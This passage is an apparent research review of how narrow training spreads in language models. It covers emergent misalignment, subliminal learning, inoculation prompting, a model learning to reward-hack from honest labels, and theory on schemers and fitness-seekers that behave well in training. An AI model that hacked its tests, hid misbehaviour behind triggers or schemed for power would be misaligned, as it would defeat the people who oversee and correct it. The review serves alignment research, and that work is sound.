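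In the original model, the assistant feature is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's answers, so it was probably active on every training example, at least at first. In supervised training, every example counts as a success. If reward strengthened whatever was active, this feature should have grown, but it shrank. This is consistent with the vote formula, because a feature that promotes good advice loses influence when the target is bad advice.

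The spread was fairly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code. After 35 steps of four secure-code examples each, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. In terms of the car example, health advice lowered the reckless-adviser weight but left more of the topic-specific rule in place than secure code did.

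Researchers still disagree about why training would favor the broad change. *Follow the Gradient* reports an argument that the broad solution is more stable than a narrow one, fits the training examples better and has more influence on ordinary text. The two-weight example is consistent with the point about influence, since a feature that already affects many predictions has steep slopes. Domingues and colleagues list other explanations, including the intent that the data implies, and say nobody has been able to test them against one another because each rests on different data, models and training methods.

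### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed that the effects of training on harmless answers can spread as they do in emergent misalignment. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to respond to requests for a bird species with 19th-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for what is now called the American pipit. When asked about gender roles, the finetuned model sometimes described itself as an AI developed in the 19th century and answered with views from that time. Training on former German names of cities produced a model that spoke as a German citizen, usually one from between the 1910s and the 1940s. Both experiments used supervised training.

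An old bird name is evidence about when the author lived. A feature for "19th-century author" would raise the probability of such names, so an update that makes the names more likely strengthens that feature. The feature also affects what the model writes about gender, so the update changes that too. An engineer who looked only at the list of birds would probably not have predicted the change in writing about gender.

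*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for traits that researchers chose in advance. Models finetuned in one area to be sycophantic, or to make things up confidently, did the same when answering questions about health, careers and car maintenance. A trained "evil" character also carried over, but less strongly.

The spread also seems to depend on which layers are updated. In supervised experiments, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how often a model showed a trained character inside the training area usually predicted how often it showed it outside. When only three neighbouring layers were updated, changing earlier layers produced more spread than changing later ones for the same amount of behaviour inside the training area. One would expect this if more of the later processing depends on the early layers.

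### A preference carried by numbers

In subliminal learning, the training data has no visible connection to the new behaviour, whereas in the experiments above a person can see the connection, at least in hindsight. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original work by Alex Cloud and colleagues, who gave a "teacher" model a preference for some animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the animal from this data and trained a "student" model to imitate what remained. The student acquired the preference too. Attempts at transfer between models with independently chosen starting weights failed.

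Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about a single small training step. Teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by some amount d while it learns the preference. For small changes, its outputs on any input shift by J × d, where J contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. The student trains to copy those outputs, so with a squared-error loss:

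student's weight change = learning rate × Jᵀ × J × d

inner product with the teacher's change = learning rate × (squared length of J × d)

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. If d was one step towards a stronger preference, then to a first approximation, copying the teacher can't weaken that preference in the student. The theorem holds regardless of what the inputs are about.

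A model with three weights, all starting at 0, shows how a preference can pass from teacher to student. Its preference for cats is w₁ + w₂, and its score for some number is w₂ + w₃. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises w₁ and w₂ by 1 each, which raises its preference for cats to 2. Its number score also rises to 1, although the training didn't target that score. A student that starts with the same weights is then trained only to match the teacher's number score. This raises its w₂ and w₃ by 0.5 each, so its preference for cats rises to 0.5. If the student were a different model, with a number score of w₃ − w₂, matching the teacher would lower w₂ by 0.5 and reduce its preference for cats to −0.5.

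Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derived the result using the kernel in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They studied a teacher that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and had extra, untrained outputs. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learned to match only these extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised digits substantially better than chance. In their formula, the number of extra outputs limits how much the student can learn from the teacher, and their experiments confirmed this.

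Real training takes many steps, and the theorem guarantees nothing beyond the first. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the agreement between the two gradients in a similar digit experiment. The agreement was weak but stayed positive throughout training, and it helped cause the transfer. A countermeasure that reduced the agreement didn't stop the student from acquiring the teacher's ability.

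Tang, Anand and Paulo then tested whether the shared starting weights are necessary. They used small language models released in several versions, which differed in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. Control students learned from numbers written by a model with no added preference. The table gives the results for the Pythia models across many training settings.

| What student and teacher shared | Runs where the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
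|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer is usually far weaker without shared starting weights, but it does occur, with a largest gain of 61 points in the bottom row. The one-step theorem therefore can't be the whole explanation. Simple statistics may explain part of the rest. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5–36%.

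Findings also differ on which training methods produce transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in three larger models when it updated all the weights, and none with plain gradient descent. Transfer appeared reliably with an optimiser such as Adam and with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia with plain gradient descent on all the weights, but needed a much higher learning rate. Their model was also much smaller, so both results could be correct.

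### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models whose narrow training was finetuning rather than reinforcement learning. The training datasets included false facts, bad medical or financial advice, a word-guessing game, and numbers generated by a model with a preference for cats. For each model, the researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through the versions from before and after finetuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens.

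This difference often revealed what the training had been about. It should have contained only noise if an update affected only the contexts it was made in. Adding it to the activations of a model trained on financial advice made the model discuss high-growth stocks in response to an unrelated request. An AI agent that could see the differences and send each model five prompts identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without the differences did so in 39%, even with fifty prompts.

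Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking, much as a reward for one action raises that action's bias on every input. They tested this by removing the shift from three finetuned models. All three then did worse on the training data and two did better on ordinary text, as expected if the shift is overfitting. The third model had changed so much overall that its result on ordinary text was uninformative.

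The same explanation predicts that more varied data would prevent the shift. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents reduced the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agents mostly failed. Mixing in ordinary documents sometimes made the models learn the intended facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. The strong traces are therefore evidence about narrow training, and the effects of a varied training run would probably spread less far than they suggest.

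### A maze without associations

Insecure code, bad advice and old bird names all had meanings before training began. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied the effect of reward on a task that had no prior meaning. They used reinforcement learning to train several language models to move through a maze of emotionally neutral emoji, where one kind of tile gave a reward and another gave a penalty. From the trained models, they extracted one direction in the activations for rewarded paths and another for punished paths, then used both to steer the models on unrelated tasks.

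The punishment direction made the models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more, express more uncertainty and repeatedly backtrack in their reasoning. The reward direction had the opposite effects, and the two directions pointed almost exactly opposite ways. Changing which tile gave the reward made no important difference, so the effects did not come from hidden meanings of the emoji. Most of the effects also remained when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training.

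The directions also worked in models that had never been in the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training made use of an estimate the model already had of how well or badly things are going relative to its goals. They call this estimate "functional welfare" and do not claim that the models experience anything.

These results show that a maze reward can become linked to a general-purpose feature. They are weaker evidence that maze training by itself changes behaviour elsewhere, because the researchers produced the effects by adding the directions to the activations. A model could use a general representation of failure to avoid a tile without its behaviour becoming more negative in other contexts.

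An independent replication by Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, measured the cosine between the two directions in the later layers, which is −1 if they are exactly opposed and 0 if unrelated. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had a cosine of 0.15 after 100 training steps and −0.86 after 375. A smaller Qwen model reached −0.54, and a Llama model that failed to master the maze ended at 0.09. Africa suggests that the link forms in models that learn the task, but only one model failed, so the cause could also be some other difference between Llama and Qwen.

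### When the spread is small or conditional

Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison of emergent misalignment so far. They used supervised training to finetune eight open models on each of 13 datasets, then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers.

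Each model's score is the increase in bad behaviour after training, divided by the largest increase possible. If a behaviour went from 20% to 60% of answers, the score would be 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. The controls scored close to zero, so finetuning alone does not cause the effect. Model size had no clear influence.

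The score for Qwen3.8-27B is the best evidence that narrow training need not spread, but the training may have been able to reach less of the network. It used LoRA, which, because of this model's unusual design, reached the parts that pass information between tokens in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of the bad answers behind its high score may be plain mistakes. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

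Standard tests can also miss a change. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code led to no misaligned answers on the eight questions used in most earlier studies, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new scale. Domingues and colleagues also cite Jan Dubiński and colleagues, who found that some common remedies only hide emergent misalignment. The treated models pass the usual tests but misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger, a cue that makes the context resemble the training. The spread is still limited, since the behaviour now depends on the context, but an engineer who never tries the right cue will not see the misbehaviour.

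*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately increased the spread. The researchers finetuned a model while an opening instruction gave it a character, such as "Competitor", then measured the gap between the trained behaviour with and without that character. For cheating on tasks, the gap was 34.6 points. It was 2.0 points when they first used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train the model to write as "Competitor" the way it normally writes without a character. With a "Playful Mentor" character, this extra step reduced the gap from 18.5 to −0.1 points.

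The special characters kept the behaviour contained as long as the model treated them as different from its default. Once the two were similar, the same training affected both. This supports the idea that training spreads through shared features. It also means that two models can receive identical updates for identical answers and generalise differently because of what they learned earlier.

### Reward training on the model's own answers

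Almost all the evidence that narrow training spreads widely comes from supervised training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning tends to disturb a model's other abilities less than supervised training does. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with both methods, then compared models that performed equally well on the new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept their old abilities almost intact, while those trained by supervised training lost a good deal, most of all in mathematics.

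The best predictor of the loss was the KL divergence between the old and new policies on the new task, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time. The nearest policy that is always right keeps the 6-to-1 ratio between the correct answers, and its divergence from the original is 0.36. If a teacher supplies only the rarer correct answer, the model has to move all its probability to that answer. The resulting policy is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30.

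Reinforcement learning favours the smaller change because the model can only be rewarded for answers it already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, a policy-gradient method with right-or-wrong rewards ends at whichever perfect policy diverges least from the starting policy. The theorem measures divergence from the new policy to the old one, but the best predictor of the loss of earlier abilities in the experiments was divergence from the old policy to the new one. In a small test with handwritten digits, the two measures predicted that loss about equally well.

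Two further experiments support their explanation. In the digit test, they worked out which correct labels would require the least change, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also tried reinforcement learning without penalties for wrong answers, and supervised training with those penalties. Forgetting depended on whether the answers came from the model itself, and the penalties made little difference.

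The size of the weight change was a poor predictor of forgetting. In the digit test, various measures of weight change accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the divergence between policies accounted for 96%. Some runs changed the weights a lot and caused little forgetting, while others did the opposite.

This result is compatible with the misalignment that Wang and colleagues produced with reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers, which the models already gave some of the time, and measured lost skills rather than changes of character. Rewarding bad medical advice reinforces behavior that is rare in a well-behaved model. If the model gives such advice 1% of the time, even the nearest policy that always gives it has a divergence of 4.6 from the original model, twice that for the rare correct answer in the example.

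Training a model on its own text is not a complete safeguard either. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the students write all the training text, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The students still picked up the teacher's animal preferences, and with less training than when they copied numbers the teacher had written.

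## Does it matter which motive was active when the reward came?

A model can refuse a harmful request because it cares about the possible victim, or because it expects its developers to retrain it if it complies. The refusals may be identical. If rewarding a refusal also strengthens the motive behind it, two models with the same training record could behave very differently once nobody can retrain them.

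Janus has argued that developers are therefore wrong to reward good behaviour regardless of the reasons for it. The underlying idea is that rewarding or punishing an output tends to strengthen or weaken the motives that produced it. Starlight's follow-up essay of April 2026 calls this the motive reinforcement thesis. Starlight adds that training on text the model did not write tends to strengthen whatever motives the model reads into it. The evidence comes from experiments like the one with old bird names.

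Starlight illustrates the thesis with two examples of private reasoning. Claude 3 Opus, under pressure to produce something harmful, wrote that it would hate every word of it. A GPT-4.1 model that had learned to act virtuously described a request for help with cheating on a test as having "extreme moral gravity". To Starlight, the first reads like real distress and the second like a performance, so rewarding the second would probably make a model more phony. But the effect of training depends on how the model itself represents such passages, and Starlight has only proposed checking this by looking for active deception features.

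### Two ways a motive could gain

The thesis combines two mechanisms, which need different evidence.

One way the motive can matter is through the words the model writes. A model that cheats openly on a coding test will usually write about it differently from a model that hides the cheating. Training makes the rewarded words more probable, so it strengthens features that favour them, including features that represent candid or sneaky authors. This effect doesn't depend on which computations produced the text. A second model that trained on the same text and processed it the same way would change in much the same way.

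The other works through activity, so the motive that was running is reinforced more than its rivals even if every rival would have led to the same words. Starlight's earlier argument from inactive units was meant to support this stronger claim. The claim also matters more for safety, because when a model conceals its motive well, there is nothing in its words for training to act on.

To separate the effect of the active motive from the effect of the words, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same answers, with a different motive active in each, and then test both in situations where the motives would lead to different actions. If the copies behaved differently, the active motive would matter. If they differed only when each was trained on answers it had written itself, the words would be enough to explain the difference. Changing only the motive is hard. Most experiments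 so far change it through the prompt, and changing the prompt has other effects too.

### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* studied what else a model learns when its hacks are rewarded. The researchers trained a model on documents explaining how to hack certain coding environments, then trained it there with reinforcement learning. When the model began hacking consistently, its scores on five measures of misalignment rose sharply.

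They then repeated the training with different instructions in the system prompt, the text a model sees before each task. Telling the model not to hack made the broader misalignment nearly 50% worse than saying nothing about hacking. The two instructions that most strongly encouraged hacking reduced the misalignment by about 70% or more. One of these asked the model to hack at every opportunity, to help the developers find flaws in their environments.

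This is roughly what the motive reinforcement thesis predicts. The reward seems to have strengthened defiance in the model that hacked against instructions and cooperation in the model that was invited to hack. But the experiment can't separate the two mechanisms, because the words probably changed along with the motive. In reinforcement learning each model writes its own answers, and a model told not to hack may well write more excuses and more about avoiding detection.

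Supervised training removes that possibility, because the answers are fixed in advance. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (January 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce, in supervised training, the harmful effect of forbidding the behaviour. If the active motive mattered a great deal, a model imitating a hack under a prompt that forbids hacks should have some defiance active, and training should strengthen it. The failure therefore favours the explanation through words. But it is a single negative result, and the imitated text may not have activated much defiance.

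### The same answers under different prompts

In October 2025, two research groups independently published much larger experiments with fixed answers. Both used inoculation prompting, which means asking for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model does not adopt it in general. After training, they tested the model with an ordinary prompt that did not include the request.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model then uses both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the finetuned model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in lower-case Spanish.

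In a second test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Trained without any special prompt, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Both runs used the same answers, so the answers alone can't have determined what the model learned.

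They then studied emergent misalignment using three kinds of training data: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music, such as liking solos on an out-of-tune recorder. All three normally cause some broad misalignment. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment in every case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

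In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still learn something useful from flawed data. They trained a small Qwen model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on code that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Four of the training prompts asked for this kind of code. With two of them, the model solved more problems properly after training than before, although every solution in its training data was a hack. This is probably because it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks without learning to hack. Similar prompts reduced sycophancy, rude replies, and a habit of judging restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned ambiance.

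These results are a serious problem for the simplest version of the activity mechanism, in which training strengthens whichever motive is active. A prompt that tells a model it is malicious should activate features for malice, so the model trains on bad answers while those features are active. It should then end up more malicious than a model trained without the prompt, but it ended up less malicious.

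Starlight explains inoculation by saying that an invited hack comes from honest cooperation, so training strengthens honesty. This explanation fits a prompt that asks for help finding flaws, but it is much less convincing for a prompt that says only that the assistant is evil.

Steering a model's activations *towards* an unwanted trait during training also seems to protect the model from taking on that trait. Wichers and colleagues mention work by Runjin Chen and colleagues that used this method. It comes close to the ideal experiment, since the active trait can change while the words and the prompt stay the same.

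### What the prompt leaves to be learned

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. The two-weight model of bad car advice from the previous section shows how this could work. There, training moved the bad answer from 3 points behind to 3 points ahead, and the "reckless adviser" feature supplied 4.8 of those 6 points.

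Suppose the training prompts include a request for reckless advice, which alone adds 5 points to the bad answer's score. Training now has to add only 1 point, 0.8 of which comes from the reckless adviser. Without that request, the model gives bad medical advice 10% of the time and bad car advice 12% of the time, so it has learned very little of either.

That resembles the Spanish experiment, but not the one with insecure code, where the narrow behaviour survived. A small change to the example can also produce the insecure-code result. Suppose the prompt adds only 2 points but has already switched the reckless-adviser feature almost fully on. Raising that feature's weight then has little further effect, so its slope during training is 0.2 instead of 2. Training must add 4 points, and nearly all of them come from the car weight, which rises to 3.85, while the reckless-adviser weight rises only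 to 0.77.

| Training on bad car advice | Bad car advice afterwards | Bad medical advice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 95% | 86% |
| Prompt supplies most of the lead | 12% | 10% |
| Prompt saturates the reckless feature | 92% | 19% |

In the last row, the reckless feature may have gained little because it was already fully active, as happens with a saturated unit or a confident policy. This mechanism is a guess, since Tan and colleagues tested prompts and measured outputs without looking at features.

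Several of their results do support the general idea. A placebo prompt, worded almost like a working one but without mention of the bad behaviour, gave no protection. In another test, they taught a Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, and afterwards "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well, and they could not explain why.

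Wichers and colleagues measured how often each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, then compared this with how well the prompt protected the model. The correlations were 0.57 for hacking in a Mixtral model, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for rude replies and 0.90 for restaurant reviews. Small changes in wording could still matter a lot. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

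The Qwen model that trained on hacks is hard to explain, because none of the prompts made it hack before training, yet they protected it. One possible answer is that a prompt can make a behaviour much more likely while leaving it too rare to observe. If the probability of a hack rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a test of a few hundred answers will probably find no hacks, even though the prompt has raised the log-odds by about 7. Wichers and colleagues suspect, more simply, that the model didn't yet follow instructions, in which case its inoculation needs another explanation.

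### Learning when to misbehave

*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* offers a rival explanation that involves neither motives nor surprise. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model can learn to show the trained behaviour only after that sentence. Removing the sentence then removes the behaviour, whatever the sentence said. The post reports that fixed, arbitrary prompts can have this effect. The effect can also hide behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt across examples reduced the problem.

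It is uncertain how much of the published effect this explains. Tan and colleagues tried a meaningless trigger string as the prompt for the insecure-code data, and it did not prevent broad misalignment. In Wichers and colleagues' coding test, instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" did much worse than real inoculation prompts. But when Alex Cloud repeated the insecure-code experiment, a random string worked about as well as a real inoculation prompt. With the prompt present, the model was also more misaligned than one trained on the same data without a prompt.

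If a model has merely tied everything it learned to the prompt, it should lose its new skills along with its new bad behaviors when the prompt is removed. But the Qwen model kept its improved coding, and the models in the Spanish experiment kept the habit that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Dependence on the prompt therefore can't fully explain those results, though it could easily be part of the explanation.

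Either way, inoculated models can still misbehave. Tan and colleagues found that a short system prompt about the code a model writes, which had not appeared in training, could still bring out broad misalignment in models inoculated on insecure code. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave on request. They also saw early signs that the protection weakens as training continues.

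### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both October papers used only supervised training, so neither shows what happens when a model earns reward for its own answers. Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. *Steering RL Training* used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems, in an environment with a loophole that allowed the model to define its own version of the function that checked its answers. The model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time before training and hacked 79% of the time afterwards. Inoculation prompts gave only modest protection, with large differences between runs and some loss of coding ability. This is less encouraging than Anthropic's result, but Anthropic's headline figures concern misalignment outside the hacking task, while this study measured the hacking itself.

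How well a prompt works also depends on how closely it matches the misbehaviour. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that for realistic reward hacking in supervised training, the prompt must be much more specific than a general invitation to hack. The vote model may explain why Anthropic's general invitations still worked in reinforcement learning.

Suppose the prompt includes an instruction to hack, and a component that responds to this instruction makes the model more likely to hard-code the answers, which it then does 60% of the time. If the learning rate times the advantage is 1, a reward for hard-coding raises the component's weight by 0.4. This strengthens the link between the prompt and the hack, which has no effect when the prompt is absent. But if the training data contains a different hack that the component doesn't make more likely, the same update *lowers*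 its weight by 0.6. Some other part of the network then has to make the new hack more likely, and that part may stay active under every prompt.

In reinforcement learning, the model usually hacks in the way the prompt led it to, so the first case should be common. The second will come up more often when the answers come from another source. This is a plausible version of the idea that reward strengthens what caused the action, but as before, the update strengthens the component because it makes the hack more likely, whether or not it affected the choice.

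### Correct answers that taught cheating

The experiment most often cited for the motive reinforcement thesis removes an instruction instead of adding one. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the wrong one. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing exceptions, and it wrote them 28% of the time.

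The researchers then discarded all the hacks. For each problem, they sampled up to ten answers to find an honest one. They filtered the results again using another model as a judge and checked many by hand, which caught two or three more hacks. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the model's reasoning. They finetuned the model on these solutions *without* the instruction that had produced them, then tested it on new problems of the same kind.

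The model hacked significantly more often than before, although it had never trained on a hack. When the researchers kept the original instruction in the training data, the hacking rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The model's reasoning explains much of this. In half of the reasoning passages, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one of them was wrong. In one passage, it considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests before deciding to write the correct function first. Most passages looked more innocent. Azarbal and colleagues picked ten at random and judged two suspicious and one borderline.

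Other OpenAI models were also trained on the same solutions, partly to check for subliminal learning, which usually depends on teacher and student sharing a starting point. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it, so the effect can't be purely subliminal.

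Surprise also explains this pattern. Suppose that under an ordinary prompt a model already gives an honest final answer 90% of the time, but reasons about passing faulty tests only 5% of the time. The error signal is 0.1 for the honest answer and 0.95 for the reasoning. Training on both mostly teaches the reasoning, which then makes hacking more likely on other problems. In a model that hacks most of the time, the honest answer is the surprising part, so training reduces hacking. In this respect the experiment is the reverse of inoculation. It removes the instruction that made the reasoning about tests likely, so training has to change the weights to make that reasoning likely without the instruction.

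Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might still lead to bad behaviour, called the result "a win for the frame of 'reward reinforces previous computations.'" He argued that the model learned to hack more because training had rewarded it for making the right choice for the wrong reasons. In November 2022, he had withdrawn very similar wording as a general claim.

A reply headed *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, after a phrase of Turner's, separates two claims that this combines. The first is that what a model writes in its reasoning affects how it generalises, and the second is that *why* it writes those words does too. The experiment tests the first claim, while Turner's older essays were about the second. The gradient favours the change that most easily makes the words more likely, which could strengthen a different computation from the one that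 produced them. The commenter still thought the second claim was probably true to a large extent, but less strongly than the first.

This criticism seems right. The training text included the suspicious reasoning, so the experiment is good evidence for the mechanism that works through words but almost no evidence about a motive that leaves no trace in them. Training on the final code alone would be a better test. If hacking still rose, the cause would have to be something other than the visible reasoning, either a hidden signal in the code or a bias in which problems survived the filter. Several commenters expected the effect to disappear, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable.

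*Steering RL Training* found a similar effect in actual reinforcement learning. In some runs the researchers identified successful hacks without error and left them out of the updates. Hacking still rose to 0.9%, while it stayed at about 0% when they penalised hacks instead. The filter had kept answers that solved the problem correctly but also tried to replace the checking function, and such attempts became more common. Motives aren't needed to explain this, because rewarding a correct solution also reinforces the attempted hack that comes with it, just as it would reinforce a pointless digression.

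### Motives that earn the same reward

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris start from the behaviour a motive causes. They call any computation that influences a model's actions a cognitive pattern, and measure its influence by how much the action probabilities depend on it, and in how many contexts. Training selects a pattern to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that increases its own influence. To predict what training will favour, they draw a causal graph that runs from the model's actions, through reward, to influence over the model's behaviour after release. They then ask how much a system with a given motive would help bring about the events on that path.

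Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motive do equally well in the basic version:

- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something else close to the cause of being selected.
- Schemers want something that influence would help them get later, such as long-term power, so they earn reward as a means to it.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour.

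An ideal member of each of the three groups would act the same way during training, so selection by behaviour can't distinguish between them, although after release one might seize power while another carried on writing code. The motive that the developer intended may earn less reward than any of the three, because a model motivated only to write correct code will sometimes miss out on reward if some of the tests are wrong.

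This limits what anybody can infer from rewards alone, and it agrees with the vote formula, in which two components that always vote alike gain equally. The motive reinforcement thesis differs because, on Starlight's view, two motives rarely lead to *exactly* the same output, and training picks up the small differences in wording. Mallen and Shlegeris's model could include those differences as part of behaviour, but a reward that depends only on the final code strengthens whichever wording the model happened to use, without favouring one over another.

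When motives are equally rewarded, other influences determine which one a model ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences "implicit priors". Pretraining may already favour some characters, and a simple motive may need fewer weights than a long list of special cases. Schemers might have an advantage because many different long-term goals lead to scheming, but a disadvantage because reasoning about the distant future takes extra computation. Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim to know how these influences balance out. They also expect real training to stop well short of the best-scoring behaviour, so the starting point can matter more. Their basic model leaves out an AI's own reflection on its motives, which could change those motives considerably.

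### Head starts and shared motives

The starting point can decide the outcome. Suppose, for example, that a "do the task" motive and a "get reward" motive favor the same action throughout training. At the start, the task motive contributes 0.04 to the action's lead and the reward motive contributes 0.01. Training continues until the lead is 3.

If each motive has a single adjustable weight and both favour an action equally strongly, their weights increase by the same amount. The weights end at about 1.52 and 1.49, and the head start has almost disappeared. If the motives later favour opposite actions, the model follows the task motive 51% of the time.

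The result is different if each motive runs through two weights in a row, one that activates it and one that gives it influence. As with the ReLU units earlier, each weight then multiplies the other's gradient, so a motive grows in proportion to its size. If each motive's two weights start equal and the steps are small, the motives keep their original ratio of 4 to 1. Their contributions end at 2.4 and 0.6, and in a later conflict the model follows the task motive 86% of the time. Swapping the two starting values would reduce this to 14%, even though the same actions received the same rewards. A real network has many layers, so it is probably closer to this two-weight case. A difference too small to notice before training could therefore matter a great deal afterwards.

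The number of contexts in which a motive is active also matters. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that general motives gain more overall than narrow ones because more of the training updates them. Suppose there are ten training environments, each with its own habit, and one general motive that operates in all of them. All weights start at 0, and each reward raises the local habit and the general motive by the same small amount. After one reward in each environment, the general motive has ten times the weight of any habit. It supplies 91% of the lead in each environment, compared with 50% if there had been only one training environment. It is also the only one of these motives that would still work in an eleventh environment.

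Starlight has suggested, while calling the idea unpolished, that gradient descent should favour local rules because it fits the weights to individual examples and then averages the results. Evolution, by contrast, tests a random mutation over a whole lifetime, so it can favour a general ability that is only slightly useful on each occasion.

In the same calculation, if the general motive affects each action only a fifth as strongly as the local habit does, its slope is 0.2 instead of 1. Its weight then grows a fifth as fast per reward, and each unit of weight adds a fifth as much to the lead. After ten environments the general motive supplies only 29% of the lead, and it would take 25 to supply half. Varied environments therefore favour general motives, but only those that already make a real difference to individual actions. Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that developers who use just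 a few kinds of reward could end up with a model that has one narrow motive for each.

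## Does reinforcement learning strengthen old circuits or build new ones?

The calculations about competing motives assumed that every motive was in the network when training began, and that rewards only changed each motive's influence. Turner's revised wording doesn't require this, because an update could make an action more likely by creating a new circuit.

If reward training selectively strengthens circuits a network already has, most of the weights should be the same before and after training. The old circuits should still produce the network's answers, and those that produced rewarded answers should have gained influence.

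In 2022, the researcher Beren Millidge wrote that he knew of almost no studies of what happens inside reasonably large policy-gradient networks. He understood shard theory to claim that such networks contain fairly separable circuits, each for a behaviour that had earned reward. He thought a network could equally be one big circuit, with every reward adjusting all of it slightly. Researchers had little to compare at the time, but developers have since released many language models in versions from before and after reward training.

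### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared weights before and after reinforcement learning for ten models and seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, counting differences of at most 0.00001 as no change. Supervised finetuning usually left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

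Almost every layer changed to a similar degree. Runs from the same starting model also tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

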